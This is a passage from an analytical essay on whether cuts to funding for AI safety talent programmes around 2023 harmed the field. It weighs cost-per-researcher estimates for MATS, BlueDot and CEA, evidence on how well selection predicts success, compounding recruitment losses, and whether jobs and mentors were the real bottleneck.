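Holton and Yagudin could not find a comparable estimate for MATS. Open Philanthropy's grants came to about $54,000 per scholar in winter 2023–24. That is $108,000 per additional safety researcher if half the scholars would not otherwise have become one, or $270,000 if only a fifth would not have. BlueDot's 2022 course cost £440 per student, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 people who entered the field without having planned to. But the course introduces people to the subject, while MATS prepares them to do research, so the cheaper course could not simply replace MATS.

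The true share for MATS is unknown. MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni in 2025 and asked how the program had helped them. Of the 123 who replied, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections. Skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger résumé may only help one applicant get a job that another would have taken. MATS treats the survey as an upper limit on its impact because successful alumni were more likely to answer.

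When CEA asked for donations in late 2023, it compared some of its work with grants from EA Funds. One calculation compared staff time spent on a CEA event with a hypothetical LTFF grant for a similar biosecurity workshop, and found CEA slightly more cost-effective. The other found that CEA's digests of the EA Forum were better value than summaries paid for by an EAIF grant, but by then the EAIF considered that grant too weak to fund, so outperforming it was little evidence of CEA's value. CEA did most of the work on both comparisons itself and warned that reasonable changes to the inputs could shift the results more than tenfold.

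Sempere, who had opposed donating to CEA, also objected that the digests were too small a sample to justify a team costing about $2 million. The digests took about six hours a week at $38 an hour, or roughly $12,000 a year. His criticism seems right, and neither calculation estimated how many people CEA had brought into AI safety.

Newer work does not use an agreed unit either. In 2025 Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch ranked AI safety video channels by multiplying viewing time by ratings for the audience and the message. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* replied that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act. Counting contact time would favor a popular video over a retreat for 30 students, even if the retreat started more careers.

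### Whether funders cut only their least useful spending

Open Philanthropy ranked its grants before raising its bar, so the grants it stopped making should have been the least valuable. This is one argument that the field lost little.

CAIS's estimates support this in the case of Atlas. At 140 research years per $1 million, student groups could match the whole benefit of the $9 million program for about $310,000. Atlas had cut its scholarships by then, but even if that saved $4 million without reducing the benefit, the program would produce only 8.6 research years per $1 million. These estimates are averages, so they don't show that student groups could have used much more money equally well.

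The best reply is that grantmakers often cannot tell which projects near a cutoff will do better. Yale's effective altruism group noticed that some students it had barely accepted into its introductory course later became very involved. McCurdy and Woodside compared interview scores from four rounds in 2019 and 2020 with students' later involvement. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant. The group stopped being selective and planned to accept everyone above a basic standard.

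Readers pointed out that the comparison included only students who had scored well enough to get in. Scores that predict little among admitted students may still be useful for deciding whom to admit. The omission of rejected students mattered less in the two spring rounds, when Yale admitted most of the people it interviewed. MATS similarly concluded that it could hope to identify applicants to its own program who were unlikely to succeed, but that fine distinctions among the top fifth were "largely guesswork".

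Open Philanthropy was mostly ranking projects with a track record, which should be easier than judging a student in an interview. So the argument is convincing for spending far below the bar, but weaker for the organizers CEA narrowly rejected. It doesn't apply to money lost through FTX's bankruptcy, which affected good and bad projects alike.

### Whether the loss of early outreach compounds

Others think the cuts did lasting damage because outreach is cheap and the people it recruits go on to recruit others. CEA's expense grants in 2022–23 averaged $3,600 per group. One former AI Safety Camp participant helped found BlueDot, according to a list by the camp's organizers that Holton and Yagudin quote. BlueDot has since trained thousands of people.

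The number of people the field loses depends on how many others each newcomer recruits. If each recruits an average of 0.3 others the next year, and those recruits do the same, a cut that turns away 100 people eventually leaves the field with 100 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 143, fewer people. At a rate of 0.8, the loss is 500. At 1 or more, the number lost each year never shrinks on its own.

But newcomers can replace one another at this stage too. Someone who missed a student group in 2023 could hear about AI safety from the news and take an online course. The growth of AI safety groups since then suggests that the field as a whole recovered quickly, though particular campuses may not have. A student group, like AI Safety Camp, would be hard to restart once its organizers had left, and it depends even more on finding new organizers because students graduate. Compounding losses are therefore most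 plausible at places such as the University of Southern California, where the AI safety group seems to have lapsed.

### Whether jobs and mentors were the real limit

A third view is that cuts to outreach mattered little because the later steps were already full. This follows from the simple model, and the 461 applicants for 60 places at MATS support it. By 2026 competition for some jobs was even stronger. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports 670 applications for one special projects role. It is based on 25 interviews with experienced professionals, organization leaders and people who match candidates with jobs.

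The same interviews complicate the argument, because some jobs stayed open for months despite many applicants. If few applicants were qualified, better early training would have helped. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* supports this view, naming a lack of context as the biggest barrier for capable newcomers. BlueDot runs a course meant to provide that context, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed qualified to advance, and other interviewees blamed employers' fear of hiring the wrong person. In that case, more outreach would only have added applicants without filling more jobs.

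Money could also have limited the field's growth. Holton and Yagudin estimated that supporting an existing researcher cost about $80,000 a year and compared that with roughly $40,000 to produce a new one. If a company or government then hires the new researcher, the philanthropist pays nothing for their later work. If the new researcher needs a grant from the same philanthropist, they compete with people already in the field. In mid-2023, the LTFF could not afford to fund many promising MATS scholars, so producing more applicants for its grants would have been worth less than usual.

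Most students lost to outreach cuts in 2023, though, would have looked for program places and jobs later, when conditions were different. MATS planned twice as many places for summer 2026 as it had in summer 2023, but it also had almost five times as many applicants. Even if an easier application form explains part of that increase, another applicant could easily have filled a missing student's place. The argument is therefore strong as a claim about how many people entered the field but weaker as a claim about how much they will achieve, especially if a few exceptional researchers account for most of the value.
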